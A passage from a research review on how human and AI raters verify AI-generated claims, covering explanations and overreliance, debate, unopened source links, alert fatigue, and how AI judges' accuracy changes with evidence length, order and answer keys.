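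Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and the researchers suggest that this taught them to rely on it less.

Persuasion probably explains the results for beer reviews. The highlighting drew attention to the words that supported the AI's answer. Length can't explain the results, because highlighting adds no words. Poor explanations are also an unlikely cause, since people did no better when a researcher chose the highlighted passages. The comparison group also saw the AI's answer, so the reasons had an effect of their own. Jain and colleagues' estimates for fact-checking support the same conclusion.

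The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers, but only when the AI was unsure. This made people less willing to accept the AI's answers in those cases, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. One reason may be that the AI was right on 18 of the 25 reviews shown this way in each set, so most of the answers that more suspicious people could reject were right.

These language models are now obsolete, but explanations from newer ones still lead people to accept mistakes, as in Irons and colleagues' 2026 experiment. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

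### When checking is cheap

Some explanations could help even if the average effect is near zero. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people often accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. An explanation that makes checking much easier should therefore help people catch more mistakes, while one that takes as long to check as the task takes to do gives them no new reason to check.

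A simple formula shows the trade-off. Suppose an AI is wrong with probability $q$, a correct answer is worth $B$, and checking costs $c$ in time and effort but always reveals the truth. Checking then pays when

$$qB > c.$$

In one experiment, a correct answer earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking its answer is worth 0.2 cents with the smaller bonus and 10 cents with the larger. At the usual base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal the pay for about half a second and half a minute of work. Participants did not know the AI's accuracy, so they could not have calculated this exactly, but they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger.

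Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Everyone saw an exit suggested by a simulated AI, and some people also saw a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

The first experiment had 340 participants. In easy mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted, because people could solve these mazes quickly without it. They had expected it to reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but it didn't. It did in hard mazes, as predicted, and an unplanned analysis suggests that it also raised overall accuracy there. The benefit for hard mazes appeared again in the experiment with bonuses.

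In the second experiment, some people got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted route, and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the highlighted path, in both medium and hard mazes. In an unplanned comparison, they did no better than people with no explanation. Both displays described the same route, so the difference came from the effort of checking it.

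In an exploratory experiment, the path turned blue wherever it continued beyond a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong suggestion. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI when its mistake is easy to see. In a final experiment, people gave up more pay for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These experiments show that explanations can help people rather than mislead them. People could have worked out the highlighted path from the maze themselves, but the highlighting saved them the effort.

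The same benefit is harder to get when checking facts, because a false date or ranking can look just like a true one, while a path through a wall is visibly wrong. The closest equivalent to a highlighted path is probably a short quotation with a link to the page, since the rater can compare it directly with the claim. But even a real quotation can mislead, whereas the simulated AI in the mazes never made a wrong route look right.

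The cost-benefit account also doesn't explain every result. It implies that people should ignore an explanation that is too much trouble to check, and do as well as they would with the AI's answer alone. This happened with the written directions. But on beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw reasons for a wrong answer did worse than people who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence. The first group must have used those explanations without checking them properly, so a full account has to include some form of persuasion as well as effort.

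The account could also be used to explain any result after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' study because the reviews were too easy and the explanations for the logic questions too complicated. That may be right, but a fair test would measure how long people take to do each task alone and to check the explanation, and then predict where overreliance will fall.

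### Arguments for two answers

Another way to help people catch mistakes is to give them the case for each possible answer. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with arguments by professional writers, who earned bonuses for convincing people. The questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All could open the story. Some also saw quotations the writers picked for each answer, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments.

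The table shows accuracy by how the researchers chose the wrong answer, which had tempted people who were short of time, people who had read the whole story, or both.

| Display | Tempted both | Tempted hurried readers only | Tempted full readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

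The quotations raised scores by four to ten points, even though half of them came from writers defending a wrong answer. People who also saw the arguments scored two to five points lower than people who saw only the quotations. The researchers see no clear effect of the arguments, but the order is the same as in Jain and colleagues' results, where people did better with evidence passages alone than with passages and the AI's conclusions.

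Lack of time probably wasn't the problem. People with the arguments took a median of 57 seconds, well under the limit and only three seconds more than people with the quotations alone. In a pilot, raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference to people who had the arguments.

People were also 1.2 points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in the argument supporting it, and 4.2 points more likely for each extra quotation. Arguments for wrong answers were no shorter than arguments for right ones, so length did not indicate which answer was right. Having three quotations on one side and one on the other could therefore shift people's choices by about eight points, even though all four are short enough to read. Raters may respond in the same way to several search results that repeat the same mistake.

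The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so a rebuttal might have exposed the weaker case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added one in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment and could decline to answer. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. The differences were not significant, and 16 judges are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. When the researchers changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure, arguments barely changed the share of wrong answers.

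Later researchers got better results from debate, mostly with judges who could not read the source. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about the same kind of story in front of human judges who saw only the passages the debaters quoted. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that human judges reached 88% accuracy with debates between AI models, compared with 60% when they had neither a debate nor the story.

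The results of the debate studies conflict less than they seem to, because the judges had access to different evidence. A judge who can't read the story gets all the evidence from the debaters, while Parrish and colleagues' judges already had the story and the best quotations from both sides. Raters who can open the sources are more like Parrish and colleagues' judges. Debate is more useful when the source is too long or too technical for a rater to use, but the rater is then also less likely to notice a misleading quotation.

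*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) helps separate the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttals. The judge was a language model, so the results are only weak evidence about human judges.

| What the judge saw | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
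| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the gain came from adding an argument for the second side. Direct debate added almost nothing on easy questions and under four points on hard ones. A second round of debate gave the judge more text but did not improve its accuracy. If human judges respond similarly, a developer could save reading time by showing one short argument for each answer.

### Amount, difficulty or persuasion

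Only the rule-list experiments test the effect of amount by itself. People clearly took longer when given more, but accuracy fell in only one of the two experiments. The planned results of the apartment experiments, which are often cited as evidence of overload, fit distraction just as well. The best support for an effect of amount in those experiments comes from the unplanned comparison with eight features.

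The maze experiments are about the difficulty of the task and of checking the explanation. Shortening an explanation helps in this case only if it makes mistakes easier to find. In hard mazes, people given only a one-line verdict made more mistakes than people given a longer explanation, a highlighted path.

Bansal and colleagues' highlighting is the clearest case of persuasion, since it added no text to read. Parrish and colleagues' quotations involve both amount and persuasion. They made people more accurate overall, but people also leaned towards whichever answer had more quotations. A developer who limits the number of quotations to save reading time therefore also has to decide how many to show for each answer.

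## What raters open, what they skip and how they tire

Limiting the number of quotations makes a difference only if raters would otherwise read them all. Click records suggest that many people leave most of the evidence unopened. In one large experiment, participants made fewer mistakes when they were shown links to sources, even though most never opened one. It is much less certain whether extra evidence tires raters and whether tired raters give worse verdicts. Radiologists, nurses and doctors learn to ignore advice that takes too much effort to check, but studies of them mostly record what they ignored, not whether their decisions got worse.

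### Links that few people opened

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For every question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

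| Display | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Opened a link, AI right | Opened a link, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | – | – |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | – | – |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% | 22.1% |

Compared with showing the answer alone, adding links raised accuracy by six points when the AI was right and ten when it was wrong. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and only 45 opened one every time they had the chance.

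Overreliance explains only part of the very low scores where the AI was wrong. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, and the wrong answers seem to have sounded more plausible than the right ones. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 78% of the time when it was wrong and 67% when it was right. Many would probably have made the same mistake without the AI.

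### How an unopened link could help

On questions the AI got wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time when they opened a link, 24.2% when they had links but left them closed, and 19.5% when there were no links. They opened links in a quarter of these cases. Taken at face value, the overall gain from links therefore splits into

$$0.25 \times (37.0 - 19.5) + 0.75 \times (24.2 - 19.5) \approx 4.4 + 3.5$$

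percentage points. Nearly half of it came from cases in which nobody looked at a source.

Kim and colleagues suggest that links may prompt people to think more slowly and carefully. People took longer when they had links, but almost all the extra time went into cases where they opened one. Those cases took 2.1 minutes on average, compared with 1.08 minutes when people left the links closed. The latter was only about four seconds longer than people without links took.

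Links might also work as a sign of credibility. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more believable, and 29 said they had gone against an answer because it had none. But this should make people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. When people left the links closed, they accepted slightly more right answers than people without links (74.8% compared with 72.7%) but fewer wrong ones (75.8% compared with 80.5%). The visible web addresses may sometimes have given a hint, since an address can contain the page's headline, but the experiment did not test this.

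The 4.7-point difference between closed links and no links could be due to chance, since it is about 1.8 standard errors if we treat every answer as independent. Participants also chose which links to open, and may have left them closed on questions where they already had reason to doubt the AI and would have done better anyway. This selection can't easily account for the whole difference, because the people who opened links would then have been right only about 5% of the time without them. Chance and selection together could account for it.

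Even people who opened a link accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although Kim and colleagues had found the linked pages relevant and mostly accurate. These people may have opened a page without finding the sentence that settled the question.

Explanations may have discouraged people from opening links, though the effect was not significant ($p = 0.086$). The missing clicks can't explain much of the harm. Where the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the links lowered the opening rate by 5.8 points and accuracy by 8.7 points. Even if each missing click had lowered accuracy by the full 12.8-point difference between opened and closed links, that would account for only 0.7 points of the fall. Most people who accepted the explanation would not have opened a source anyway. Warren and colleagues' participants also opened less of the evidence when they had an explanation, but they did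 not accept significantly more mistakes.

How often people check also depends on the setting. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people over video calls as they used ChatGPT and thought aloud. These participants checked sources in 30 of the 47 cases (64%) where ChatGPT gave any, compared with 26% in the online experiment. A developer who tests a display with an observer present may therefore overestimate how often raters will check sources at home.

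Unopened links are unlikely to cause evidence overload, since raters don't read the linked material. For the same reason, a developer can't assume that adding links gives raters more evidence.

### Slower work, poorer work and reported tiredness

Slowness, mistakes and tiredness don't always occur together. When Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link, they took about twice as long but were right more often (60.1% compared with 49.2%). Someone can also feel tired and still give correct verdicts, or accept one mistake after another without feeling tired.

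In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) measured reported burden and behaviour as 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw any advice the AI gave, which was always sound, and could then change their minds. One group received advice every time. The other group had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the eight decisions.

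The result depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 with the highest ratings, whom the researchers call experts, those who always received advice accepted it 38% of the time on the last two decisions, compared with 53% for those who had gone without it twice. Among the rest, those who always received advice accepted it slightly more often (73% compared with 68%).

An exploratory analysis suggests that the experts with constant advice became less willing to accept it. When their first choice was wrong, they accepted the correction 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later ($p = 0.082$). In the other group, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The first group's decline looks like fatigue.

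But there are several reasons to doubt that interpretation. Eight decisions are too few to show what happens in a long rating session. The group with constant advice also received two recommendations to switch to another good option, whatever they had chosen, so some may have grown tired of being contradicted. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but they studied few experts and could have missed one.

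The evidence about burden is weaker still. After the session, experts with constant advice rated their mental burden at 2.6 on a five-point scale, and the other experts rated theirs at 2.1. The researchers estimate that this difference raised acceptance of the advice by 2.3 percentage points, which is small next to the 15-point gap between the two groups. The people with less confidence in their skills reported the most burden (2.8) and accepted the most advice.

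Since the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment also can't show whether tired people accept more of an AI's mistakes or start ignoring its advice. These would have opposite effects on a rater. Ignoring an AI makes a rater less accurate if the AI is right 95% of the time, but may do no harm if it is right 60% of the time, as it was on the sentences Jain and colleagues sent to people.

Raters can improve with practice over months, as Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters probably did. We can't tell from that improvement whether their fortieth verdict in one sitting was worse than their first.

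### Radiologists who stopped checking

In the ten-month field study *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists formed their own opinion of an image before looking at the result from an AI tool. In all three departments, the AI result usually differed from the radiologist's opinion and came with no explanation.

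Breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day and had less than three minutes for each. Their tool marked suspicious areas on the mammogram, but they tended to glance at the marks and dismiss them. One said of a result, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." Radiologists who estimated children's bone age from X-rays did not regularly use their tool's results in their judgments either. Only the lung specialists did so, examining each spot the tool had marked and often changing their diagnosis as a result.

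Wolczynski and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the mental effort of dealing with AI advice drives professionals away from it. Lebovitz and colleagues put more weight on time pressure and the lack of reasons for the AI's advice. The radiologists did not have too much to read, since the tools gave them only a few marks on an image or a single estimated age, far less than a rater gets from ten passages.

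The lung specialists were overstretched too, so workload alone can't explain the difference between departments. The value of checking may explain more of it. A lung specialist could scroll through the scan to see whether a marked spot was part of a harmless blood vessel, and the tool occasionally found something the specialist had missed. Breast radiologists had come to believe over the years that most of the extra marks were false alarms. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which people check advice when the likely benefit exceeds the effort.

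Nobody knows whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore the tool, because the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to patients. If raters also ignore an AI assistant, their accuracy should drift back towards the baseline, not below it. They would lose the benefit of its correct verdicts and the time they spend glancing at it, but they would also avoid its mistakes.

### Alerts in clinical software

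Hospital software shows doctors and nurses warnings and reminders, for example about a drug they are about to prescribe. Staff override many of these alerts, and researchers call the underlying problem alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used health records to compare two possible causes. One is cognitive overload, from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitization, in which people stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Wolczynski and colleagues cite the study as evidence that large numbers of recommendations substantially reduce acceptance.

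Overload and desensitization would call for different changes to a rating display. If raters are overloaded, a developer should show less material for each item. Shortening the material would not fix desensitization, because raters would still see the same thing on item after item. For example, they might stop noticing the warning above each of Jain and colleagues' displays.

People who receive more alerts seem to pay less attention to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study in British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But the study relied partly on nurses' own reports, and it compared different nurses at one point in time, so busier wards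 may have caused both the alerts and the loss of vigilance.

Research on patient monitoring shows a similar pattern. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable sensors, 30 of 48 studies of alerts found mainly negative effects, and 14 found positive ones. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alarms or switch them off.

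The relevance and timing of alerts matter as well as their number. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described dismissing alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. They welcomed alerts that saved them from remembering something. One participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them, so low reported fatigue does not necessarily mean that alerts work well.

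Raters differ from these clinicians because reading evidence is their main task, whereas an alert interrupts someone who is trying to do something else. Overriding an alert can also be the right decision, if the alert is irrelevant. High override rates are therefore good evidence that people stop using poor advice, but not that their judgment has deteriorated.

### Surveys and arguments from 2026

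Recent writing about fatigue from checking AI output is mostly self-reports and argument. Miranda, Parreño and Rivera (2026), in *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts*, collected answers from 1,054 students at three universities in the Philippines. They placed at most 145 students, about one in seven, in a category for strain from verifying AI output, where the most common complaint was mental exhaustion after checking many outputs.

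The figure could overstate or understate how common the problem is. The interviewers asked students directly whether they had ever felt "tired, overwhelmed, or unmotivated" when using AI, which encourages them to say yes. But they did not ask every student specifically about checking. Miranda and colleagues did not measure whether tired students missed more errors, and the students were using AI for their own coursework, not rating its answers.

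Gəruslu (2026) argues in *Human Oversight and Overload* that AI tools move software engineers' effort from writing code to reviewing it, and that long outputs with several alternatives wear engineers out. Seven of the column's eight sources are blogs, LinkedIn posts and similar pieces by practitioners, and only two of the eight deal with cognitive overload. Its graph of productivity falling as hidden costs rise is an illustration with no measurements.

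Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *Managing Verification Debt* that AI systems produce scientific claims faster than experts can check them, and that researchers build up a "debt" when they rely on unchecked claims in later work. Their commentary has no data on raters, but they also argue that a brief answer can rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to check. If that is right, a word limit is a crude way to protect raters from tiring work.

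### How much direct evidence there is

It is plausible that extra evidence tires raters and so makes them less accurate, but this claim has almost no direct support here, because none of these studies tests all of it. Wolczynski and colleagues come closest, but they varied how often people received advice, not how much evidence came with each item, and the later decline among experts was not significant. The clinical studies support the narrower claim that professionals stop attending to advice when it is frequent, unexplained or usually irrelevant.

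A developer could test whether tiredness lowers accuracy by comparing raters given three passages per item with raters given ten over a whole session, with the items in random order so that later ones are no harder. If tiredness is the cause, the gap in accuracy between the two groups should widen as the session goes on. If raters can't handle ten passages even when fresh, the gap should be there from the first few items.

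Such a test would need roughly 120 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra five-point decline in the group with ten passages, or more if some people tire much faster than others. This assumes that each rater judges 60 items and is right about 75% of the time, and that the developer compares the first 20 verdicts with the last 20. The developer should also count the raters who quit early, because if the most tired raters leave, the accuracy of those who remain will make the longer display look less tiring than it is.

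## Automated raters given more evidence

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, and these can be fairly accurate. Jain and colleagues' assistant got 87.7% of sentences right. An AI rater doesn't tire, but its accuracy can still change with the length, order and relevance of what it is given. In the experiments so far, having the right document usually raises AI raters' accuracy much more than having extra documents lowers it. The main exceptions are when small models are given long prompts and when the material looks like an answer key.

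### Curated evidence that contained the verdict

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all from 2024 or early 2025. The models had to reproduce the ratings of 6,137 political claims by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and the models could also answer "not enough information". The main score was macro F1, which averages performance over the six labels and is 1 if every rating is right.

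| Model | Claim only | Web search | Six curated summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Built-in reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average when models had just the claim. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 0.38. Web search helped the OpenAI models a lot but not Google's, which almost never cited a source.

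The curated evidence came from PolitiFact itself. GPT-3.5 condensed each of about 24,500 articles into a paragraph, and the researchers added PolitiFact's verdict at the end. For each claim, a search then picked the most similar summaries. The summary for the claim itself was among the top six 98% of the time, so the models' task was mostly to recognize it and copy its verdict.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the key limitation is access to the right information, not how models reason over it. Their experiment supports the claim about access better than the claim about reasoning, since a model that has the verdict needs little reasoning. The result is a fair guide to how well AI can recognize claims that professionals have already checked, but a much weaker guide to how well it can judge a new sentence from a chatbot, for which no fact-check article exists. Even the web search scores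 partly reflect finding a published verdict, because 46% of the fact-checks by GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article.

Scores did not fall when the models had nine summaries instead of three. GPT-4o's score went from 0.89 to 0.90, and that of Llama 3.2 11B, a smaller model from Meta, went from 0.61 to 0.66. This is a weak test of overload, though, because the matching summary was usually first in the list. When it was missing, the models seldom gave the correct answer, "not enough information."

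In the table, GPT-4o mini did worse with web search and summaries together than with summaries alone. The search version is a separate model, so the extra material may not have caused the drop. Plain accuracy fell less, from 86% to 84%.

### With and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from the company Hosho, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) changed what an AI rater saw while keeping the model and instructions the same. In one test, three models judged 1,100 claims, first without the source document and then with it. Their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad claims a model flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest of the three, did far worse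 without the document than the cheapest did with it.

Better retrieval doesn't always improve verdicts this much. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) compared two search systems on 7,890 claims, using an older type of model trained for fact-checking. The better system found a complete set of evidence for 55% of the claims, compared with 43% for the other, but verdict accuracy rose only from 68.1% to 70.1%. A combined score, which gives credit only for a right verdict with complete evidence, rose by 9.6 points, so mistaking it for accuracy would greatly overstate the improvement in verdicts.

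### The same evidence in a longer prompt

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of prompt length. Five open-weight models judged whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. The prompt always contained the necessary evidence, and the researchers padded it with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas until it was about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They also placed the evidence at 11 different positions, from the start of the filler to the end.

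Accuracy generally fell as prompts grew, and it was lowest when the evidence was in the middle of the prompt. The table shows results for one of the three collections of claims. The last two columns show each model's best and worst accuracy across prompt lengths when the evidence was exactly halfway through the filler.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence, no filler | Halfway, best length | Halfway, worst length |
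|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 76% | 53% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 81% | 69% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% | 83% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 82% | 83% | 71% |

At the prompt lengths where they did worst, the three small models did worse with the evidence than without it. The two large models lost between 6 and 11 points at their worst lengths and nothing at their best. Both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens rather than at the longest prompt.

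This is evidence overload as defined for people, because none of the added text was misleading. But the added text was about llamas, whereas real search results resemble the claim. That could make them more distracting, though they may also contain useful background.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models fail on long prompts because they can't find the relevant part. Their tasks were exam questions, arithmetic and programming, so the results apply to rating only indirectly. With about 30,000 tokens of essays inserted into the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could still repeat the exam question and its background word for word 97% of the time, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24 points.

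The researchers then blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the background and the question had changed. Accuracy still fell by 21 points. Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 blank spaces inserted, GPT-4o lost one point on the exam questions and seven on arithmetic, while Gemini 2.0 lost four on the exam questions.

One remedy was to have the model copy out the relevant text and then answer from the copy alone. On arithmetic problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, another small model, from 36% to 67%. Kumar and colleagues tried something similar when they had an AI rater restate the source before judging a summary of it, but accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%. The results may differ because the model in the arithmetic test no longer had the long text in its prompt when it answered.

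### Irrelevant, wrong and redundant documents

Kumar and colleagues also tested more realistic distractions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2025, looked for errors in answers that other AI systems had written from retrieved passages. Human annotators had already marked the errors.

| Shown with the answer | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 12.4 |
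| The source of a different answer | 76% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92% | 7.5 |

Adding two, five or ten irrelevant documents to the true source lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the true source with the wrong one was much more harmful. The model flagged more text of every kind, and some of the extra flags happened to land on real errors, so the wrong source would have looked helpful to a developer who measured only the share of errors found.

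*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) also found little harm from irrelevant text. Most of its AI raters, which judged whether requests and replies were safe, scored about the same with or without it. Relevant background clearly helped on one of its two datasets.

Shortening the source did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash either. Kumar and colleagues showed it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it had the full source, and raised slightly more false alarms. The full source had not been overloading the model, though a developer could accept the small loss in accuracy to save money.

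The most surprising drop in accuracy came when the researchers gave the model a short, relevant and correct human-written summary along with the original article. The model was judging sentences in news summaries, and its balanced accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.8%. The share of errors it caught rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%.

By the break-even reasoning used for human raters, the model gained about 9 points on faulty sentences and lost 39 on correct ones. The extra summary would therefore raise accuracy only if more than

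$$\frac{39}{9+39} \approx 81\%$$

of the sentences were faulty. A likely reason is that two good summaries can choose different facts from the same article. The model seems to have treated anything missing from the human summary as an error, even when the article supported it. The result held up in two repeat runs, but it comes from one model and one set of articles.

On questions with a single correct answer, adding that answer to the source raised balanced accuracy by five points, from 85.2%. So an answer key helps an AI rater when a question has only one right answer, but can mislead it when there are many.

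### Whether the newest models still show these effects

Most of these models are at least one generation old. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on several sets of answers to compare. Prompts in one set range from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

| AI rater | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
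| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7% | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 75.0% | 58.5% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 56.2% | 56.1% |

Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities without writing any text, did much worse on the longer prompts, but GPT-5.6 did not clearly do worse. However, each prompt length has a different set of only 41 to 59 items, and the items in the longer prompts may be harder. Even Haiku's drop of 14 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. A proper test would put the same items into prompts of different lengths, as Bernardelle and colleagues did with older models.

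The order of the material still affects the verdicts of cheaper models. When Subramanian swapped the two answers in a pair, Haiku 5.5 changed its verdict 29% of the time. GPT-5.6 did so 10% of the time without reasoning and 1.4% with it, and Opus 5.5 with reasoning did so 2.6% of the time. Running each comparison in both orders exposes these reversals but doubles the cost.

The newest models can also still be swayed by how an answer is presented. Adding a book reference to the worse of two answers changed about 30% of GPT-5.6's and Opus 5.5's verdicts, even with reasoning. Making the worse answer longer changed only 3%. If the edits left the answers otherwise unchanged, as intended, the appearance of authority did far more harm than the extra length. But elaborate presentation can matter too. On another benchmark, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was about 11 points less accurate when the wrong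 answer was the more elaborate one.

Subramanian's results with answer keys fit those from the news summaries. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each question, and smaller models checked whether a response agreed with it. On pairs where one answer was objectively correct, 11 of the 14 small models reached 90% to 93% accuracy with this help, while none had exceeded 85% without it. On another benchmark, where each item has four candidate answers, Kev-4B improved from 45% to 80% on mathematics but fell from 45% to 28% on following precise instructions, where many responses can be acceptable. Some of these changes may be due to the change in task, since the models had previously chosen the better answer directly.

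### Similar results from different causes

An AI rater and a person can both lose accuracy when given a long list of evidence, but for different reasons. A person who has ten passages and time to read only three may never read the decisive one. A model processes its whole prompt, so it doesn't skip passages for lack of time, but it may still give the decisive one too little weight.

The effect of position also differs between people and models. A person who starts at the top and stops early would miss evidence at the end, whereas Bernardelle and colleagues' models did relatively well when evidence was there. The test with blocked filler has no obvious human equivalent. It resembles putting blank pages between a passage and a question, which would hardly trouble a person who could turn back.

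The parallel with human raters is closer for misleading material. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their AI rater relied on the human summary because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly explain why people accept an AI's answer when checking it takes too much effort. But Kumar and colleagues measured only the model's verdicts, and they call their explanation an interpretation. A model also doesn't get bored or try to avoid unpaid work, so a bonus or a shorter shift would not help.

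Something like a long shift could still arise if a developer had a model rate many items in one conversation, because earlier items would lengthen the prompt for later ones. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids this.

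## Trials of shorter, staged and selected evidence

Raters usually read only a small part of the evidence they are shown, so several research teams have tried to shorten it or show it in stages. AI summaries save some time without a measurable loss of accuracy, and short lists of questions and answers have made people more accurate. But most of these methods rely on an AI to choose what to leave out, and few of the trials measured what happens when it chooses badly.

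### Full web pages or AI summaries

In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked 200 crowdworkers to judge 120 political statements, 20 for each of PolitiFact's six labels. Workers saw search results with titles and snippets. When they clicked on a result, half got the full web page and half got a list of points from the page, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Each statement received judgments from five workers in each group.

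| Measure | Full pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Individual verdicts that matched PolitiFact's | 31% | 31% |
| Most common verdict of five workers matched | 42% | 38% |
| Average distance from the right label, in steps | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Time for 600 verdicts | 23.67 hours | 20.50 hours |

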